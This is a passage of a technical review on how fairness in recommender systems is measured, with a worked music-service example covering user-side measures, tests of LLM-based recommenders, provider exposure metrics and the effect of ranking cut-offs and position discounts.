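Researchers seldom compute this because, as Wang and colleagues explain, a proper distance d between individuals is hard to define. Requiring similar outcomes for everyone instead amounts to assuming that all users are alike. Data on users' age or background are often missing or private, and even with such data, researchers have no correct answer to check a definition of similarity against.

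Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, propose a measure that brings similarity back in. They call it Pairwise User unFairness (PUF):

$$\text{PUF} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs } u,v} \text{sim}(u,v)\,|S(u) - S(v)|$$

PUF is the average difference in effectiveness between two users, taken over all pairs of the m users, with each pair counted once and each difference weighted by how similar the two users are. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is calculated from their past behaviour. One option is the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users have interacted with divided by the number that at least one of them has interacted with.

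The running example contains no earlier history, so suppose the listeners' past plays overlap as their likes do. Listeners 1 and 2 share one song out of three, which gives a similarity of 1/3. Listener 3 shares no songs with either, so both of those similarities are 0. PUF is then (1/3) × (1/3 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 + 0 × 0.5), or about 0.06, which is close to perfectly fair. The biggest difference, between listeners 1 and 3, has no effect on the score because their similarity is 0.

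The team tested PUF on the top ten recommendations from seven collaborative filtering recommenders, using four datasets (one of music, one of short videos and two of films). In one experiment, they filled each user's list with relevant items, as far as there were enough, and then switched one tenth of the users at a time to irrelevant items. They expected unfairness to peak when half the users were well served. PUF and the standard deviation followed this pattern, but unfairness measured by the Gini index kept increasing as more users received irrelevant items.

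Rampisela and colleagues count this against the Gini index, but that is debatable. Suppose every user scores either 1 or 0. The standard deviation is 0.3 whether one user in ten scores 0 or nine in ten do, while the Gini index is 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Anyone who thinks the second case is less fair has a reason to prefer the Gini index.

In another experiment, the team compared PUF with UF, an older measure of whether similar users receive similar items. The team constructed a fair case, in which the most similar users had the most equal scores, and an unfair case, in which they had the most unequal scores. PUF was near 0 in the fair case and higher in the unfair one, though still below 0.2. UF stayed at about 0.8 in both because it doesn't account for whether users like the items. PUF took under 40 seconds to compute per recommender, while UF and the envy measures took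 between four and 34 minutes.

On the real recommendations, PUF agreed most closely with the standard deviation and shared its main weakness. Both can rate a recommender as fair when it finds nothing relevant for nearly all users, because the differences between users are then small. On the video data, one recommender found a relevant item for only 4 per cent of users, about a third as many as a closely related method. Of the seven recommenders, it had the best PUF (with NDCG as the effectiveness score) and the best standard deviation, but the worst Gini index.

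The PUF scores on the video data were also tiny, between 0.0001 and 0.0003 with NDCG, because most users shared hardly any history. The team concludes that the standard deviation makes such a service look less fair than it is. That conclusion holds if dissimilar users have no claim to equal quality. But the people least similar to anyone else are those with unusual tastes, like listener 3, and they may get poor recommendations most often.

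### Recommenders built on large language models

A large language model writes text in response to a request, called a *prompt*. Used as a recommender, it reads the titles a user has liked and writes a list of new ones. An evaluator then matches these titles against the hidden part of the data, allowing for small differences in spelling. Researchers can also state in the prompt that the user is a woman or is over fifty, then change that one detail and compare the lists.

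*Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides tests of these systems into four types, three of which concern users. The earliest of the three comes from a 2023 framework called FaiRLLM. It measures how much a list changes when the prompt includes a sensitive attribute, for example by calculating the Jaccard index of the two lists. Ma and colleagues object that a changed list isn't necessarily unfair, because the change may reflect a real difference in taste. If mentioning listener 3's age replaced b and a with d and f, the lists would have nothing in common, but recall would rise from 0 to 1.

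The second type measures whether the user benefits. The third adapts measures to one domain, such as jobs, and often borrows them from classification. For instance, "equal opportunity" requires equal true positive rates for all groups. In a recommender, the true positive rate is recall, so checking for equal opportunity is the same as measuring the usual gap in recall between groups.

Deldjoo and Nazary (2024), in *A Normative Framework for Benchmarking Consumer Fairness*, set out the benefit-based approach most fully. They generate three kinds of list: a *neutral* one from the user's history alone, a *sensitive* one from a prompt that adds the user's real gender or age, and a *counterfactual* one from a prompt that assigns everyone the same gender or age. They then compute the change in benefit relative to the neutral list:

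$$\Delta B = B(\text{sensitive or counterfactual list}) - B(\text{neutral list})$$

The benefit to users, B, is either the hit rate or a score for the quality of the ranking, and ΔB is the change in B when an attribute such as gender is mentioned. The unfairness score is the difference between two groups' ΔB. In the framework's illustration, mentioning gender raises the benefit by 0.12 for men and lowers it by 0.15 for women, so the score is 0.27. The framework also includes "intrinsic fairness", which compares the groups' benefits from the neutral lists alone, as researchers do with older recommenders.

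Deldjoo and Nazary tried this on 80 MovieLens users, with zero, one or two worked examples in the prompt. Of the six gender differences and six age differences, only one was statistically significant, an age difference of 0.055 (p = 0.022). They conclude that age-based fairness is a concern, especially with more examples.

The evidence for this is weak. With twelve independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 46 per cent. The published decimals also fit a split of 7 younger and 73 older users. If so, one more hit would change the younger group's score by almost 0.05. The paper describes older users as the favoured group, but by its own definitions, its table shows a loss for them. The framework is more useful than this first result, mainly because it requires researchers to state which list they treat as the fair one.

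Rampisela and colleagues ran a larger comparison in *Stairway to Fairness*, with up to 16,611 users per dataset. They prompted each model once with the user's history alone and once with three sensitive attributes added. Adding the attributes hardly changed effectiveness or fairness. The clear exception was Ministral-8B on the music data, where NDCG fell from 0.31 to 0.21 and the Gini index across individuals rose from 0.64 to 0.75. The models date from 2024 and are far smaller than current ones, which may respond differently.

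*FairEval* (2025) points out that small changes in a prompt's phrasing can change a user's list, so a fairness score may partly reflect how the researcher worded the prompt. Setting the model to give the same answer each time, as Rampisela and colleagues did, removes random variation but not this dependence on wording.

*FairEval* also adds personality to the attributes that researchers test. *PerFairX* (2025) applies ten measures to ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and reports tensions between fitting lists to a user's personality, treating demographic groups fairly and recommending accurately. *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems* (2026) looks for bias using prompts that describe a personality. But people may want recommendations that suit their personality, so a list that changes with personality is even weaker evidence of unfairness than one that changes with gender.

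Other researchers have applied the classifier test to language models. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) describes a small add-on that removes information about chosen attributes from the model's internal representation of a user. On two datasets, it made those attributes harder to infer while keeping recommendation quality competitive. This avoids the problem of prompt wording, but a model without information about users' gender may still give women worse recommendations than men, so the gap between groups needs to be measured separately.

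## How is fairness to items and their providers measured?

When the music service shows each listener only two songs, the three lists have six places between them. The songs share those places very unevenly:

| Song | Artist | Times in a top two | Listeners who like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | established | 3 | 2 |
| b | established | 2 | 1 |
| c | established | 1 | 0 |
| d | newcomer | 0 | 1 |
| e | newcomer | 0 | 1 |
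| f | newcomer | 0 | 1 |

Newcomers hold none of the six places, although half of all likes are for their songs. Some item-side measures use only the third column of this table. Group measures also use the second, and measures that compare exposure with relevance use the fourth.

### Exposure alone

In *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023) looked for every measure of fairness to individual items that ignores relevance, and found eight. Most compare the items' actual exposure with an equal split, in which each of the six songs would appear once.

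The Gini index can be calculated for songs as it is for listeners, using exposure instead of recall. The differences between all pairs of songs add up to 22. Counting each pair twice gives a numerator of 44, and the denominator is 2 × 6 × 6 = 72, so the Gini index is 0.61. This calculation gives first and second place equal weight. With the logarithmic discount, songs a, b and c have exposures of 2.63, 1.63 and 0.63, and the index rises to 0.64 because song a is in first place twice.

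*Entropy* measures how evenly exposure is spread. If there are n items and p_i is item i's share of all places,

$$\text{Entropy} = -\sum_i p_i \log_n p_i$$

Normalized entropy is 1 when all items have equal shares and 0 when one item has everything. If songs with no exposure are counted as zero, the shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 give a normalized entropy of 0.56.

*Jain's index*, which comes from research on computer networks, squares each item's exposure E_i:

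$$\text{Jain} = \frac{\left(\sum_i E_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i E_i^2} = \frac{36}{6 \times (9+4+1)} \approx 0.43$$

Jain's index equals the fraction of songs that appear if those songs share the places equally. Rampisela and colleagues warn that this interpretation fails when the items that appear get uneven exposure, as they nearly always do. Here half the songs appear, but the index is below one half.

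Two simpler measures only count items. *Coverage* is the share of items that appear at least once, here 3/6 = 0.5. The *fraction of satisfied items* is the share that appear at least a minimum number of times. That minimum is the number of places divided by the number of items, rounded down. With six places and six songs, the minimum is one, so this score is also 0.5. With twelve listeners, there would be 24 places and a minimum of four, so the two measures could differ.

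Suppose the service replaced song a with song c in listener 3's list. Songs a, b and c would then appear twice each. The Gini index would improve to 0.5, Jain's index to 0.5 and entropy to 0.61, while coverage would stay at 0.5. Newcomers would still get no exposure. All four formulas give the same score whether a gain in exposure goes to an obscure newcomer or to an established artist's least popular song.

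One of the eight measures, *violation of coverage disparity*, compares how often the items in each pair of similar items appear and counts only differences above a tolerance. If songs b and c are similar, their difference is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, and with a tolerance of 0.1 the violation is 0.4. The formula only covers items that were shown to somebody, so it leaves out song d, which never appears, even if d is just like song a.

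### Comparing groups of providers

The most direct group measure compares a group's share of the catalogue with its share of exposure. *A Unifying and General Account of Fairness Measurement in Recommender Systems*, by Amigó, Deldjoo and colleagues, describes one such measure, *disparate exposure*, which takes ranking positions into account. Newcomers have half of the songs and no exposure under any position discount, so the difference is 0.5.

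Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define *demographic parity* as equal average exposure per item in both groups. This is equivalent to requiring each group's share of exposure to match its share of the catalogue. In the example, the averages are 2 and 0.

*Ranking-based statistical parity*, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2020, handles any number of groups. It starts from the chance that an item of group g reaches a user's top k:

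$$P_g = \frac{\text{places held by items of group } g}{\text{items in } g \times \text{users}}, \qquad \text{RSP} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the } P_g}{\text{mean of the } P_g}$$

P is 6/(3 × 3) = 0.67 for established artists and 0 for newcomers. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.33, so the score is 1, where 0 would mean equal chances and 1 is the worst possible score with two groups.

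Other researchers set a target distribution and measure how far the groups' shares of exposure are from it, often with the same Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures calibration for users. If each group should get half, the divergence is 1 × log₂(1/0.5) = 1. The choice of target doesn't matter in the example, because the two groups have the same number of songs and the same number of likes. If newcomers had nine songs and established artists three, a target based on catalogue size would give newcomers three quarters of the exposure, while an equal split would still give them half. Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, also mention basing the target on an estimate of the make-up of the actual or potential providers. This could be quite different from the make-up of the catalogue if, say, few women have had the chance to publish.

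A group can have its proper share of a list and still be ranked at the bottom. Yang and Stoyanovich therefore compare the group's share of the top 10, top 20, top 30 and so on with its target share, giving more weight to the earlier cuts. Zehlike and colleagues instead test whether a protected group is significantly under-represented at any depth. Only Yang and Stoyanovich's measure also counts over-representation as unfair.

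Such tests can detect little in a single short list. If a coin toss decided whether each place went to a newcomer or an established artist, the top two would include no newcomers a quarter of the time. Three lists in a row would have this result only once in 64 times, so the pattern is much harder to attribute to chance when the lists are considered together.

Exposure can also be added up for each provider. The *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021) describes how the organisers of a contest for search engines did this for the authors of scholarly documents. An author's exposure in one ranking is

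$$e_a = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-1} \prod_{j=1}^{i-1}\big(1 - p_j\big) \times [\text{document } i \text{ is by author } a]$$

The bracket is 1 if the author wrote the document and 0 otherwise, γ is the reader's patience (the chance of continuing to the next place), and p_j is the chance that the reader stops at document j because it was what they needed. A good result near the top therefore reduces the exposure of everything below it. Suppose γ is 0.5 and listeners stop half the time after a song they like. Second place then gets an exposure of 0.25 for listener 1, who likes the song above it, and 0.5 for listener 3, who doesn't.

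Counting places by provider can give a very different result. If one artist made both a and b, that artist would hold five of the six places, but neither the song-level scores nor the comparison with newcomers would show this.

### Exposure against relevance

All the measures so far would penalise a service for hiding songs that nobody likes. Singh and Joachims use a job site to show why relevance might matter, and also why sorting by relevance isn't enough. Six applicants have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79, 0.78, 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The first three are men and the last three are women. The women's average relevance is 0.03 lower, but sorting by relevance gives them an average exposure of 0.39, against 0.71 for the men. That is about 45 per cent less. (The paper says 30 per cent, which is roughly the difference in absolute terms.)

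Their *disparate treatment ratio* compares exposure per unit of relevance:

$$\text{DTR} = \frac{\text{exposure}(G_0)/\text{relevance}(G_0)}{\text{exposure}(G_1)/\text{relevance}(G_1)}$$

Both quantities are averages over a group's items, and a score of 1 is fair. In a nearly identical version of the job example, the sorted ranking scores 1.75. Requiring equal average exposure there lowers the ranking's quality, measured by DCG (NDCG before normalisation), from 3.819 to 3.803, or less than half a per cent. But Singh and Joachims note that this requirement ignores relevance, so it would produce the same ranking if the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and about every second applicant would then be a poor match. Making exposure proportional to relevance avoids this problem.

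A related ratio replaces exposure with expected clicks, which the paper models as exposure multiplied by relevance. In the running example, newcomers have no exposure, so both ratios are 0 or infinity, depending on which group is in the numerator.

*Ranking-based equal opportunity*, also from Zhu and colleagues, has the same form as their measure of statistical parity but counts only pairs of a user and an item that the user likes. Established artists have three such pairs, and the top-two lists include all three: song a for listeners 1 and 2, and song b for listener 1. Newcomers also have three pairs, but the lists include none of them. The chances are 1 and 0, so this score is also 1. *Pairwise* measures similarly check whether a relevant item ranks above an irrelevant one equally often for each group. They need the complete ranking, so they have no score at k = 2.

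*Equity of Attention* sets accumulated attention A against accumulated relevance R for each item and adds up the gaps:

$$\text{unfairness} = \sum_i \left| A_i - R_i \right|$$

Raj and Ekstrand call this the *inequity of amortised attention*. If we count appearances as attention and likes as relevance, songs a, b and c each appear once more than they should, and d, e and f once less. The gaps add up to 6, or 1 when divided by the six places. Half of that 1 is the share of places that would have to go to different songs, which is three of the six.

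The original version uses the relevance that the system predicts, so nobody has to collect the true preferences. But a system that wrongly predicts low relevance for newcomers can give them little exposure and still get a good score.

Adding everything up across users creates a separate problem. Suppose the service showed d and e to listener 1, a and f to listener 2, and a and b to listener 3. Every song would then appear exactly as often as its number of likes, so the inequity would be 0. But only one of the six places, song a for listener 2, would hold a song the listener likes. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) raise this objection in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* and propose measuring exposure separately for each *information need*, meaning one search query or one user.

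Within one information need, they require items of equal relevance to get equal exposure on average. No fixed ranking can satisfy this. Listener 1 gets a first and b second and likes both, so the list is perfect for the listener but gives a more exposure than b. If the service tossed a coin each time to decide which song comes first, the two would be equal in the long run, and listener 1 would still get only songs they like. The target for each item is its average exposure over all rankings that put the most relevant items on top. Unfairness is then the squared distance between actual exposure ε and target exposure ε*, which has three parts:

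$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon^* \rVert^2 = \underbrace{\lVert \epsilon \rVert^2}_{\text{disparity}} - \underbrace{2\,\epsilon \cdot \epsilon^*}_{\text{relevance}} + \underbrace{\lVert \epsilon^* \rVert^2}_{\text{constant}}$$

Suppose second place is worth half of first place and lower places are worth nothing. The target for each liked song is then 0.75. Listener 1's fixed list has a disparity of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, a relevance term of 2.25 and a constant of 1.125, so its total is 1.25 − 2.25 + 1.125 = 0.125. The coin toss would reduce this to 0. Listener 3's list has the same disparity and constant but a relevance term of 0, so its total is 2.375. Putting the six songs in random order each time would give a total of 0.75, which is worse than the current list for listener 1 but much better for listener 3.

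Putting items in random order minimises disparity but makes the lists less relevant, a trade-off that Diaz and colleagues found in their experiments. They propose varying the amount of randomness and plotting disparity against relevance to compare systems at the same level of relevance.

*Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) adapts this approach to recommenders, with an exposure value for each pair of a user and an item. Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?*, set out two measures that follow from it. II-F (individual user to individual item) averages the squared gaps over all pairs. AI-F (all users to individual item) first averages each item's exposure over all users, so too much exposure to one listener can make up for too little to another. The mismatched lists described above show how much this matters:

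| Measure (0 is perfectly fair) | Present lists | Mismatched lists |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of appearances | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Ranking-based statistical parity | 1 | 0 |
| Inequity of amortised attention, per place | 1 | 0 |
| AI-F | 0.065 | 0.009 |
| Ranking-based equal opportunity | 1 | 1 |
| II-F | 0.19 | 0.31 |

The mismatched lists have only one place with a song the listener likes, down from three, but four of the six scores improve and only II-F gets worse. A later version of the amortised measure, also in the collection by Rampisela and colleagues, compares attention and relevance for each user before averaging, and it would also get worse. An evaluator who pools the users should therefore report effectiveness as well.

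The 2024 paper also includes measures that compare how an item fares with how it would fare under a different arrangement. One is the percentage of items that fare at least a tenth worse than they would if the service ordered all items at random. It excludes items that nobody likes, such as song c. Songs a and b do better than under random ordering, while d, e and f do worse, so the score is 60 per cent. Another measure, an item-side version of envy, is the most an item could gain by taking another item's places. Songs d, e and f would gain from such a swap, so the lists are not envy-free for songs, although no listener would prefer another listener's list.

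### One framework for all of them

Many of these formulas look like variations on each other, and Amigó and colleagues tried to express them in a single framework. They classified 46 entries from the literature by five properties: the benefit (exposure or effectiveness), who receives it, how finely the measure divides people or items into groups, what counts as fair, and whether the measure uses ratings, sets or rankings.

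The framework gives every pair of user u and item i a utility ψ(u,i), which measures how useful the item is to the user, and an exposure φ(u,i), which measures how likely the user is to come across it. Their product is the effectiveness of the exposure. Dividing each quantity by its total turns it into a probability distribution over all pairs, which can be summed within any grouping of users or items to give each group's share. *Inequity* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual shares and a target. The target can be equal shares or shares proportional to either group size or utility.

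Two kinds of benefit, two sides and three targets make twelve measures of inequity. The framework adds six measures of *dependence*, which use mutual information:

$$I = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Here x is a group of users and y is a group of items. The result is 0 if knowing a user's group tells us nothing about which group of items the user gets. Amigó and colleagues give the example of a job site that serves men and women equally well and gives every kind of job its due exposure, but recommends different kinds of job to men than to women. Checking the site against a target for users alone or items alone would not reveal this difference.

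The running example shows the opposite case. Every listener sees only established artists, so dependence is 0 for any division of the listeners, but inequity between the artists is at its maximum of 1. The team got the same result when it tested a baseline that recommends the most popular items to everyone.

Some of the older measures are exact special cases. If each song is its own group and the target is equal shares, inequity is log₂ 6 minus the entropy in bits. Here that is 2.58 − 1.46, or about 1.13. Entropy is therefore the same measure on a reversed scale. Equal exposure for single songs is statistical parity with groups of one, and proportionality to merit becomes equality when all items have the same merit. *Equity of Attention* adds that attention proportional to relevance for every item is also proportional for every group. The reverse doesn't hold, because one newcomer could receive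 the whole group's exposure.

Singh and Joachims' click-based ratio requires clicks to be proportional to relevance. Since clicks are exposure times relevance, relevance cancels out when each group contains only one item, and the measure then requires equal exposure for every item, however irrelevant. They doubt that the measure makes sense for individual items.

Other measures fit the framework only loosely. The Gini and Jain indices have the same target as entropy but calculate the distance from it differently, so they can rank two unequal services differently. Jain's index and the disparity term of Diaz and colleagues are both based on the sum of squared exposures. Coverage fits worst, because it doesn't count anything an item gets after its first appearance. The divergence formula would also give an infinite result for a target based strictly on likes, because song c has a sixth of the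 exposure and no likes. Amigó and colleagues avoid this by requiring every utility to be above zero.

They also ran the framework on six recommenders and three baselines, with data on academic papers and films. Whether fairness reduced effectiveness depended on the target. When exposure was supposed to follow utility, a baseline that knew all the users' preferences was both perfectly fair and the most effective. When exposure was supposed to follow group size, the perfectly fair baseline was random order, which was among the least effective. They also report that the two neural recommenders were fairer than the matrix-factorisation methods under the utility target. Their tables don't quite support this, because one of the matrix-factorisation methods, weighted matrix factorisation, had by far the lowest inequity on both datasets (0.04 and 0.03, against 0.17 to 0.24 for the neural recommenders).

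The framework makes the choices behind a measure explicit, but people still have to make them. Even measures with similar components can rank services differently. Raj and Ekstrand also put the group measures into common notation and concluded that nearly all share the basic idea of weighted exposure. When they applied the measures to book recommendations and scholarly search, those that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another.

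### Does exposure stand in for what providers gain?

Artists presumably want exposure because it brings them fans and income. In *Fair ranking*, Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) accept that a measure based on ranking position is often useful, but argue that it can miss much of what providers gain.

Two providers can benefit differently from the same ranking position. If employers discriminate, a woman and a man who are equally visible on a job site will not get the same number of interviews. Patro and colleagues cite a study of online hiring by Sühr and colleagues, in which the effect of fair ranking algorithms on outcomes depended heavily on the job description and the candidates' profiles. The value of exposure also depends on when it comes. A news story needs readers while it is current, and ranking first does not help a candidate once the vacancy is filled. A measure that adds up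 exposure over a month would still count late exposure as full compensation for exposure missed earlier.

An item's position also doesn't fully determine how much attention it gets. The page layout, the size of the images and the summaries next to the results affect what people look at, and many services change these often. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* cites evidence that items that stand out visually draw more attention than their position would predict. This problem is easier to fix than the others, at least for a service that can measure attention directly.

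The attention an item gets in one list also affects how it does in others. Early clicks affect an item's later rank, and people are more willing to choose what others have chosen. A hundred views in an artist's first week may therefore help the artist more than a hundred views a year later. Many services also show "similar items" next to each item. If song c appeared as a similar song on the page for song a, it would benefit from the attention a gets, but a score based only on the main lists would not count this. Some listeners will also arrive from search engines or social media, which the service does not control.

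Providers also adapt to the rules. If every song had equal exposure, each of the six would get a sixth of the places. If the artist behind song d uploaded a near-copy, that artist would get two of seven equal shares, or 29 per cent of the places instead of 17. Adding up exposure by provider would prevent this gain, unless the artist also opened a second account. Making exposure proportional to likes would help only if the original and the copy had to share their likes. Other responses are harder to judge. Patro and colleagues mention restaurants that improve their quality and creators who leave their own field to copy whatever is popular. The platform may also be a provider, with private data and control over the ranking, as when Amazon sells its own brands.

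Amigó and colleagues answer that the exposure and utility functions can include most of these complications, so the framework stays general. This is mathematically correct, but someone still has to find out how much a view in the first week is worth, or how employers respond to a woman's profile. Patro and colleagues suggest using simulations and models of particular markets to find out, and note that researchers outside the companies seldom have the data they need.

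A better defence of exposure is that the platform directly controls it. Amigó and colleagues call exposure "system-driven" and leave the judgement of usefulness to the user. Singh and Joachims compare recommending an item to giving a medical treatment, with the click or purchase as its effect. On this view, an exposure measure evaluates the platform's own conduct, and it would be odd to give a music service a worse score because listeners disliked a song it had shown them fairly. Raj and Ekstrand reject the word "treatment" here because exposure already affects providers and so belongs with the system's impacts.

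The defence works as long as nobody reads the score as a measure of how well providers do. Even then it has limits, because a platform also controls its page layout and its lists of similar items, which most exposure formulas leave out, and it can often predict how users will respond. If a job site knows that employers skip women's profiles at every position, it can predict that equal exposure will lead to unequal interviews, and it could offset this by ranking women higher. Under an exposure measure with an equal target, that correction would count as unfair to men.

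## Should the whole ranking be measured, or only the top?

The song scores so far counted only the top two places in each listener's ranking. The service also ranked the other four songs, and an evaluator could count some or all of those places too. Depending on which places the evaluator counts, newcomers' share of the exposure in the same three rankings ranges from none to half.

### How the scores change with k

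An unweighted exposure score for full rankings can't distinguish between recommenders, because every full ranking contains each song exactly once. If all six places count equally, each song has an exposure of 3 over the three lists, so the Gini index is 0 and newcomers have half of the exposure. Any other three rankings would get the same scores, even if they put the newcomers last for everyone.

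A cut-off makes exposure scarce. With m users, n items and a cut-off of k, the lists have k × m places in total. If k × m is smaller than n, some items must get no exposure. At k = 1, the three listeners have three places for six songs, so at least three songs must go unshown. Rampisela and colleagues point out that some very large datasets, such as the music dataset LFM-1b, also have fewer places than items.

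The table shows the three rankings' scores at each cut-off, along with the lowest and highest Gini index that any three rankings could have at that cut-off.

| Places counted | Gini index of exposure | Possible range of the index | Newcomers' share of exposure | Recall of listeners 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.72 | 0.50 to 0.83 | 0% | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| k = 2 | 0.61 | 0 to 0.67 | 0% | 1, 0.5, 0 |
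| k = 3 | 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.50 | 22% | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| k = 4 | 0.22 | 0 to 0.33 | 33% | 1, 1, 1 |
| k = 5 | 0.14 | 0.10 to 0.17 | 40% | 1, 1, 1 |
| All six, no discount | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1, 1, 1 |
| All six, logarithmic discount | 0.17 | at most 0.20 | 37% | 1, 1, 1 |

The Gini index falls steadily as k grows, but much of the fall occurs because the highest possible score also falls. Inequality is greatest when a service with n songs shows everyone the same k songs, which gives an index of 1 − k/n. With six songs, this limit drops from 0.83 at k = 1 to 0 at k = 6, where the fairest and least fair lists are the same. The index falls from 0.39 at k = 3 to 0.14 at k = 5, but at k = 3, 4 and 5 it lies two thirds of the way from the best possible score to the worst, so it would stay constant if we rescaled it to its possible range.

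The best possible score doesn't improve steadily either, because the places don't always divide evenly among the songs. When six songs share nine places as evenly as possible, three of them appear once more than the others. Rampisela and colleagues saw the same effect in data from the music service Last.fm, where the best possible value of Jain's index was higher at k = 3 than at k = 5.

The gap in recall between the best-served and worst-served listeners is 0.5 at k = 1, 1 at k = 2, and 0 from k = 4 onwards. An evaluator who chose k = 2 would report that the service fails listener 3 completely, but would report perfect equality with k = 4. The listeners might not agree that they are served equally, since listener 3 has to get past two unwanted songs to reach song f. NDCG, which takes order into account, is 1, 0.88 and 0.57 for the three listeners at k = 4.

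### The case for a cut-off

People can only respond to what they see. If the app shows two songs, song d gains nothing from being third instead of sixth, because nobody plays it in either case. Rampisela mentions that even k = 1 is realistic for phone apps with room for a single recommendation and for systems that recommend in conversation.

The drawback is that a cut-off treats the places just above and just below it very differently, but treats all the places below it alike. Newcomers hold four of the six places in third and fourth position, so they are close to the top two. At k = 2, the service still gets the same exposure scores as one with the same top two songs that puts newcomers last in every list. The engineers who run it would want to know the difference, because a small change to the model might bring song d into the top two of the present lists, while the other service would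 need a much bigger change.

In real data, the items ranked just below the top may be less promising than in the example. Rampisela and colleagues took one recommender's rankings and measured five places at a time, moving down from places 1–5 to places 5–9. On the Last.fm data, the Gini index improved only from about 0.91 to 0.88, while the relevance scores fell from a range of 0.12–0.48 to 0.04–0.25. The places just below the top were thus nearly as concentrated on a few items as the top, and they suited the users less.

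The top of a ranking also doesn't always have a clear end. Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, expect people to see more items in a social media feed than in the results of a single web search. A feed has no fixed cutoff k, and two people scrolling through the same feed may stop at very different depths.

### A discount is a model of attention

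Measuring the full ranking with a position discount avoids a sharp cutoff. Song d gets more credit for third place than for sixth, and the evaluator has to decide how quickly readers' attention fades instead of where they stop.

Under the logarithmic discount, newcomers get 37 per cent of the exposure and the Gini index is 0.17. Both figures are close to the worst this discount allows, although they look far better than those for k = 2. Newcomers would get 36 per cent if the service put them in the last three places of every list, and 64 per cent if it put them in the first three. The highest possible Gini index is 0.20, which would occur if all listeners had the same ranking.

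The range is so narrow because the logarithm flattens. In a list of 100 items, the last seven places together weigh more than the first place. In a catalogue of 10,000 items, the top ten places would hold only about half a per cent of all exposure, so the score would mostly describe places that hardly anyone reaches. This seems a serious objection to using the logarithm on long rankings, although using it within a top ten does little harm. Sapiezynski and colleagues propose a measure whose discount the evaluator can adjust to the setting.

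With the other common discount, the result depends on the fixed fraction, or patience, that the evaluator chooses. Rampisela and colleagues cite one study that sets patience to 0.5 and another that sets it to 0.8. On the three rankings, the two settings give very different results:

| Discount over all six places | Newcomers' share | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 37% | 0.17 |
| Patience of 0.8 | 37% | 0.17 |
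| Patience of 0.5 | 16% | 0.45 |

The first two rows agree only because the lists are short. In the catalogue of 10,000 items, a patience of 0.8 would give the top ten places 89 per cent of the exposure, while the logarithm would give them half a per cent.

Discounts with the same name can have different formulas. The logarithmic discount in the preprint by Raj and Ekstrand gives first and second place the same weight, whereas the version used here gives second place 0.63 times the weight of first place. Rampisela discusses a version of the inequity of amortised attention in which weights fall in equal steps, from 1 in first place to 0 in place k. The last item users can see therefore counts as unseen, and at k = 1 the formula divides by zero.

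Full rankings are also hard to obtain, because someone who studies a service from outside sees only what it displays. This was a problem for Raj and Ekstrand when they used the pairwise measures, which need more than the top few places. For book recommendations they had the models, so they could compare each test book's score with those of 10,000 books the user had not rated. For the scholarly search contest they had neither the full rankings nor the systems' relevance scores, so they had to leave the pairwise measures out.

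Measuring the whole ranking makes more sense when a list is meant to cover everyone, as in college rankings or university admissions. Raj and Ekstrand note that researchers tested many fair-ranking measures in these settings. An applicant in fortieth place may care a great deal about moving up to thirtieth, but a song probably gains nothing by moving from four-hundredth place to three-hundredth. For a music app, measuring only about as many songs as fit on the screen is therefore the better test of what artists receive. The full ranking is still useful for finding out why they receive it.

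### How strongly published measures react

A measure can include a cut-off k in its definition and still not depend on it. Rampisela found this in *individual fairness disparity*, in the version that divides each item's exposure by its relevance. The measure averages the differences between pairs of items relevant to a user. The original formula does not exclude items outside the cut-off, so items that nobody sees still count as having exposure.

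Listener 3 likes song f, in third place, and song d, in fourth. Their logarithmic weights are 0.5 and 0.431, a difference of 0.07, and the original formula uses this difference for every k. Unseen songs should have an exposure of 0. With that correction, the difference is 0.5 at k = 3, where only f is visible, and 0.07 at k = 4, where both are.

Rampisela tested the measure on recommendations from one model, on four datasets, at cut-offs of k = 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20. On every dataset, the original score was the same at all five cut-offs. It began to vary once the formula set the exposure of unseen items to zero, but the direction depended on whether the formula also rescaled each user's score. On a large MovieLens dataset, unfairness grew with k without the rescaling and shrank with it. A service comparing a list of 20 films with a single recommendation would therefore reach opposite conclusions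 about which is fairer, depending on the version it used.

The repaired measure still counts listener 3's list as perfectly fair at k = 2, because the listener sees neither f nor d and the difference between them is 0. Rampisela confirms that this version gives its best score when the top k contains as few relevant items as possible. A measure with a cut-off must respond to k, but that alone doesn't make it a good measure.

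In *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results*, Raj and Ekstrand varied the list length and the discount for lower positions in measures of fairness between groups of providers. They used book recommendations, with authors grouped by gender, and scholarly search, with authors grouped by their countries' economic development. List length made no difference on the search data, but on the book data it affected the measures that divide one group's exposure by another's, and Zehlike and colleagues' test for under-representation at any depth.

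The running example suggests why ratios are sensitive to list length. Established artists get 1.5 times as much exposure as newcomers at k = 5, twice as much at k = 4, and 3.5 times as much at k = 3. At k = 2, newcomers get no exposure, so the ratio is infinite. Raj and Ekstrand used smoothed logarithms instead of plain ratios to handle such cases, but the scores still changed with list length.

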